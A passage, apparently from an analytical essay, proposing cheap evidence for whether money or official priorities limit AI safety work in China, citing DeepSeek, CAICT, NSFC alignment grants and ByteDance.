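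Three measures that cost almost nothing would provide the best evidence. DeepSeek could publish the tests it has reportedly run, CAICT could name the models in its results, and the standards committee could add questions on biological weapons to the compulsory test. A lack of money cannot explain why these measures have not been taken. Commercial secrecy might explain the first two, but the third depends only on what officials consider important.

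Corvino's view would gain a lot of support if a public funder advertised well-paid, long-term posts in alignment and many strong candidates applied. The number of applications for the NSFC's small alignment grants in 2023 would provide some initial evidence. A weak response would suggest that people are less interested than they seemed to him in Beijing, or that too few have the training.

If a developer raises a lot of money and its research budget grows, but safety's share of its spending stays flat, then a shortage of money was not what held its safety work back. Checking this requires figures that the companies have so far kept private. ByteDance may provide a rougher test sooner, when its new department and a team training a frontier model first need the same chips.
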